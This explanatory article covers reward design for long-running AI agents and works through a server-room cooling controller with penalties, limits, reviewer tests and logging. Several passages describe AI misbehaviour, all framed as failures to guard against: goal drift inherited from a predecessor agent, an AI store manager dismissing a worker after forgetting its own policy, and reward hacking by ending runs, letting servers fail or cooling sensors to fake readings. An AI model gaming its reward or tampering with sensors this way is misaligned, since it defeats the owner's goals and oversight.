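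An AI agent's memory has also failed in a real shop. Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). Four months later its AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten a policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By September the shop was losing money fast, judging by the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

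Keeping a full record for the agent to read can also lead it to repeat an earlier agent's drift from the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise the profits of a simulated hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had strayed from it, they often continued to stray. An operator who upgrades the model behind a five-year-old cooling agent should therefore probably pass on the maintenance records but not the old agent's reasoning.

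### Reminders, supervisors and training

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests countering goal drift by treating the agent's goal as something that itself needs maintaining. The idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. The paper compares goal drift to a body's failure to hold its temperature and proposes two loops. A fast loop restates the original task at intervals, tracks the current goals and checks for departures from them. A slow loop revises the goal, or asks a person, when the departures persist.

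This proposal is untested. Restating the task should help an agent that has lost track of its instructions in a long context, but the *BioBlue* models drifted in a short one, even though they were shown the rewards at every step. The slow loop could also cause harm if the agent revises the goal alone. A cooling agent that keeps missing 21 degrees might change its target to 25, so for a standing duty, a person should always approve changes to the goal.

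*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a second agent to supervise an unchanged working model and steer it back towards its overall goal when it drifts. It gives two reasons for not training the working model: long runs make training expensive, and reinforcement learning can fit a model too closely to its training environment. On a standing duty, the supervisor would have nothing to correct most of the time. Rewarding it for each correction would give it a reason to let the working model drift first, so its reward should depend on the condition the agents are meant to maintain.

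Training the working model on an ongoing duty requires an environment that keeps running. Some now exist, such as StoreBench, a simulated online store for both testing and training agents. The designer again faces the choices from earlier sections, starting with when to give reward.

In the vending-business task of Shi and colleagues, a reward based only on the final score would give GPT-6.1 Sol one number for about 3,950 tool calls. The designer could instead give a daily reward equal to the change in net assets. Without discounting, these rewards add up to final net assets minus starting net assets, so complete runs keep the same ranking and the agent gets 180 rewards instead of one.

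This works because the business has to accumulate something. If the duty were to keep the machines stocked, the total reward for daily changes in stock levels would again depend only on the first and last days, so an agent that filled the machines on day 180 would receive as much reward as one that kept them full throughout.

A training run also has to end, even if the duty continues. Counting leftover stock in the final score works like a handover reward, because the agent doesn't lose points for buying goods that will sell after day 180. But the score values every unexpired item at full cost, whether or not anyone will buy it. An agent with 2,158 unwanted units in the warehouse on the last day gets full credit for them, even if they expire on day 181.

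## A worked specification for a cooling controller

Cooling a server room is a simpler task than running a vending business, and researchers have published complete rewards for it. Most of these rewards subtract one penalty for electricity use and another for temperatures outside a band. Together, the two penalties determine how much extra power is worth using to remove one degree of overheating. A designer who wants to keep a room between 20 and 26 degrees using little energy can start by calculating this tradeoff for existing rewards.

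### What one degree is worth in published rewards

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, train a controller for a simulated data centre with two zones and a band of 20 to 26 degrees. With their weights filled in, the reward at each step is

r = −0.5 × E/E_max − 0.0025 × D/T_max

Here E is the power used for heating, cooling and ventilation, D is the total number of degrees outside the band across both zones, and E_max and T_max are scaling constants. One degree outside the band in one zone therefore lowers the reward as much as using 0.005 × E_max/T_max of power. The paper gives no value for either constant, so a reader can't calculate this amount. If E_max were 100 kW and T_max 10 degrees, one degree would be equivalent to only 50 watts. For one degree to be equivalent to 20 kW, E_max/T_max would have to be 4,000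 kW per degree, which is hard to believe for a 491-square-metre building.

Even so, the controller had the smallest temperature violations of any controller compared. This may be partly because it could only choose from a fixed list of thermostat settings, which limited how far it could let the room overheat.

*Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (Mostakim, Batley and Saha, 2026) uses the same simulated building and does give its constants. The penalties are 0.00005 per watt and 1 per degree, with equal weights, so one degree is penalized as much as 20 kW. These penalties did not keep the building within its band of 18 to 27 degrees. In September, under the better of the paper's two controllers, the building was above 27 degrees 7.2% of the time, or about 52 hours.

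Their printed formula also conflicts with their text, which describes the penalty as zero inside the band. The formula measures discomfort as |T − 27| + |T − 18|, which equals 9 everywhere inside the band and rises by 2 for each degree outside it. Their code presumably differs from the formula. Copying the formula literally would double the exchange rate and add a constant penalty to every step, which would give the agent more to gain from ending a run.

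Sinergym's *Rewards*, the documentation for the simulator both groups used, gives the same formula and warns designers to adjust the constants for each building. For example, suppose a large hall uses 1,000 kW for cooling and the reward treats one degree of overheating as equal to 20 kW. The agent would then get a higher reward by switching off half the cooling, unless the hall became more than 25 degrees too hot. Sinergym also offers a version that scales the penalties with a moving average, but the exchange rate between degrees and kilowatts then changes while the agent is learning.

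Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, had a language model write the reward:

R = 1 − |T − target|/5 − 0.5 × P/100,000

P is the total power of the servers and the cooling equipment. The code then replaces any result below −1 with −1. The code doesn't specify the unit of P, but if P is in watts, one degree affects the result as much as 40 kW.

At 100 kW, the reward falls to −1 when the room is 7.5 degrees from its target, and further overheating doesn't lower it. With a target of 23 degrees, the reward is the same at 31 degrees as at 45. At 400 kW or more, the reward is −1 at every temperature, so the agent can't learn anything from it. One of the paper's examples is a hall whose heat load rises from 700 to 900 kW.

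Li and colleagues nevertheless report average violations below 0.2 degrees in simulation. Their simulated rooms probably used too little power for the cut-off to matter, or they did not measure power in watts. Either way, the reward could fail without warning in a larger hall.

### A reward with numbers

Suppose the servers in the room give off 100 kW of heat, and the cooling equipment uses 24 kW on average to remove it. With the cooling off, the room warms by 1 degree a minute. The controller acts every five minutes. Electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and one point of reward represents 1 kWh, so every penalty also has a price in dollars. A suitable reward for each step is

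R = −E − 2d − 400u − 100h

- E is the electricity used for cooling during the step, in kWh. It is normally 2.
- d is the number of degrees by which the room is outside the range from 21 to 25.
- u is the share of the servers that heat has shut down.
- h is 1 if a backup thermostat had to take over during the step, and 0 otherwise.

The success measure is the share of time the room spends between 20 and 26 degrees, the range the owner wants. The training reward penalizes temperatures below 21 or above 25 degrees. The controller tends to hold the room near 25 degrees to save energy. If the servers suddenly produce 20 kW more heat, the room warms by 1 degree before the controller can act again, so the one-degree margin just keeps it within the owner's range.

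The penalty of two points per degree per step is equivalent to the penalty for using 24 kW. If running the room one degree warmer saves 3% of the cooling power, or about 0.7 kW, the controller has no reason to overheat the room to save energy. If the room settles more than one degree above 25, the controller loses more points for the temperature than for all the power used in cooling.

**The price of a failure.** Suppose an outage costs the owner $720 an hour, which is $60 or 400 points per step. The agent should lose 400 points at every step of the outage, or 38,400 points over eight hours. If it instead lost all 38,400 points once, when the servers shut down, it could gain from a long outage, because servers that are off need no cooling. It would save 2 points per step and recover the whole penalty after 67 days if nobody restarted them. Because u is a share, the agent also can't gain by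 letting one rack in ten fail, which would save about 0.2 points per step and lose 40.

The owner should check that this outage penalty gives an acceptable trade-off. One extra eight-hour outage a year counts as much as 18% of the year's cooling energy, so the controller would accept the outage to save 20%. If the owner finds that unacceptable, the penalty is too low, or the controller also needs a limit on outages.

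The backup thermostat takes over if the room reaches 28 degrees. The 100-point ($15) penalty for a takeover covers the time somebody spends looking into the alarm. The agent still loses points for energy use and overheating while the thermostat is in charge, so it can't save points by leaving difficult hours to the thermostat.

**The time criterion.** The room has to stay cool for years, so the designer should compare finished controllers by their average reward over at least one full year, to cover every season. A discount factor of 0.999 with reward centring is a reasonable choice for training. A factor of 0.99 would understate the total penalty for an eight-hour outage by about a third, while 0.999 understates it by about 5%. The specification has no terminal states, so when a training run stops at a time limit, the learner still bootstraps from the estimated value of the last state.

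### Limits and prices

The best-documented live trials included only energy use in the reward and handled everything else with limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controlled the chillers of a university campus and of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The reward for each five-minute step was minus the energy used. To maintain comfort and safety, the trials used 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on sensor readings.

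At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the action limits. A set of neural networks predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each combination. The program discarded any combination likely to break a sensor limit, with an extra margin where the networks disagreed. It then usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty, but sometimes tried another to gather data.

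Each trial lasted three months. The agent used about 9% less energy than the usual hand-written rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the sensor limits about as often as those rules did.

Luo and colleagues chose limits because they found it very hard to get penalty values from the building managers. The managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they couldn't list every limit in advance either. Some limits conflicted, so at certain steps no combination satisfied them all, and the researchers worked with the managers to find out which limits were really necessary. The building's control system could also switch back to the ordinary rules, and it sometimes took control from the agent.

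A limit and a penalty can lead to different decisions. Suppose the room would settle at 26.2 degrees on a hot afternoon unless the controller starts a second chiller, which uses 30 kW more. The penalty for being 1.2 degrees above the owner's band is equivalent to 29 kW, so a controller with only the penalty leaves the chiller off, and the room stays above the band all afternoon. A controller with a limit of 26 degrees starts the chiller. But if the controller cannot keep the room from exceeding 26 degrees, the limit does not distinguish between 27 degrees and 34, whereas the penalty is larger at 34.

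*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) ranks the requirements and penalizes the agent only for the most important one it violates. Energy use counts only once the agent has met all the hard requirements. Over a two-month evaluation, the controller used 28% less energy than the existing rules, although it ran chillers below their minimum load more often. With this ranking, the designer doesn't have to assign a weight to each requirement, but even a tiny violation of a hard requirement outweighs any energy saving.

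There is also some evidence that checking each action works better than penalties alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) describes a study in which correcting unsafe actions before they took effect led to much less overheating than reward shaping did.

For the server room, it makes sense to use both a temperature limit and a reward. The controller discards any setting likely to take the room above 26 degrees in the next 15 minutes, then uses the reward to choose among the rest. If no setting is left, the thermostat takes over until the room has been in its temperature band for an hour.

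The limit works only if the predictions behind it are accurate. In the early networks of Luo and colleagues, the proposed settings had almost no effect on the predictions, because the old rules had rarely varied those settings and the networks could predict well without them. Ordinary measures of prediction error didn't reveal this, so the researchers wrote tests based on known facts about the plant. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. A network that predicted no difference failed the test.

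### Checks for the reviewer

A reviewer can test the reward before training by writing simple policies by hand and running them in the simulator. The 26-degree limit and the thermostat should be off at first, because they could hide a fault in the reward.

| Policy | Expected result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cools normally | −2 per step | |
| Lets the room warm to 27 degrees and cools it again, every hour | −3.9 per step | A result above −2 |
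| Switches the cooling off | About −400 per step or worse | A result near 0 after the servers fail |
| Overheats the room to end the run | A discounted return of about −400,000 or worse | A return of about −30 |
| Cools the sensors instead of the room | An alarm, then the thermostat takes over | A steady reward above −2 |
| Cools normally for three years | Steady time in the band | A slow decline, or inputs outside their training range |

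The second policy causes faults and repairs them, and it scores lower because the reward gives no points for a recovery. Any bonus added later for bringing the room back into range has to stay below about 2 points, the penalty for going one degree over for a single step.

Doing nothing is the best policy under any reward that penalizes only energy use. For example, *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) rewards the cooling-tower agent only for low power use, and a separate agent manages the temperature of the servers. A reviewer who tested the first agent alone would find that idle towers score best, so the test has to cover the rewards of all the agents that share the job.

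The fourth test uses the same behaviour as the third but checks the return the training code actually calculates. From 25 degrees, the room reaches 35 in ten minutes, and the agent loses 30 points on the way. If the simulator stops there and the code treats this as a termination, the agent loses nothing more. Normal cooling has a discounted return of −2,000, so destroying the room would score far higher.

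No reward based on sensor readings can pass the fifth test on its own, but the specification can make tampering harder. Suppose the room has six sensors at the servers' air inlets, and the reward uses the second-highest reading. One faulty sensor that reads too high has no effect, and the agent would have to cool five sensors to hide a room that is too hot everywhere. The reviewer should cool the sensors one after another and confirm that the reward doesn't improve until the fifth sensor is cooled.

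The alarm is based on a heat balance. If the cooling removes 10 kW less heat than the servers produce, the room should warm by about 6 degrees in an hour, ignoring heat lost through the walls. If the sensors still show 24 degrees, something is wrong with them, and the thermostat should take over. The thermostat must be switched on for this test.

Training runs might cover 30 days, so the last test, at three years, would be about 36 times as long. The simulator should include the slow changes that Luo and colleagues found in real plants. Dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient until they were cleaned, and temperature sensors drifted until recalibration made their readings jump. Energy use may therefore rise between cleanings, but the share of time in the band should stay about the same. The test would also show that a one-time outage penalty, which looks sufficient over 30 days, fails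 after 67.

The reviewer should then run all the trained controllers through the same simulator and look for behaviour that nobody thought to write by hand.

### Live trials and what to log

Few controllers of this kind have run in a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the studies had run a controller in one. Ullah and colleagues found that 5 of 28 data-centre control studies had used physical hardware or a working site, and 18 had used only simulation.

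One of the exceptions is *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), which tested two controllers in a house. Compared with a constant set-point, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy (95% interval 2.6% to 38.3%), and a controller that planned with a model of the house saved 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to show which controller was better. The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a third less engineering work in another house, but they had difficulty making the controller safe when it first started.

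Measuring a saving is difficult because weather and demand change from day to day. Luo and colleagues let the agent and the ordinary rules control the plant on alternate days, and left out the first two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The owner of the server room could do the same with the thermostat. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed valve controller that instead compares the result every five minutes with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

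The log for the server room should contain at least the following:

- The readings of all six sensors, as well as the one used in the reward.
- Each term of the reward separately. A steady total can hide a rise in overheating that lower energy use has paid for.
- The settings the agent chose and the settings the equipment received. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, the building's safety checks could change an action before it took effect.
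- The predicted and actual temperatures, and how many settings passed the 26-degree limit. A falling number may warn of a conflict before no settings are left.
- The time, cause and length of each thermostat takeover and each period outside the band.
- Every repair, cleaning, recalibration and software change. Without these records, an engineer could mistake a recalibrated sensor for a sudden change in the agent's behaviour.
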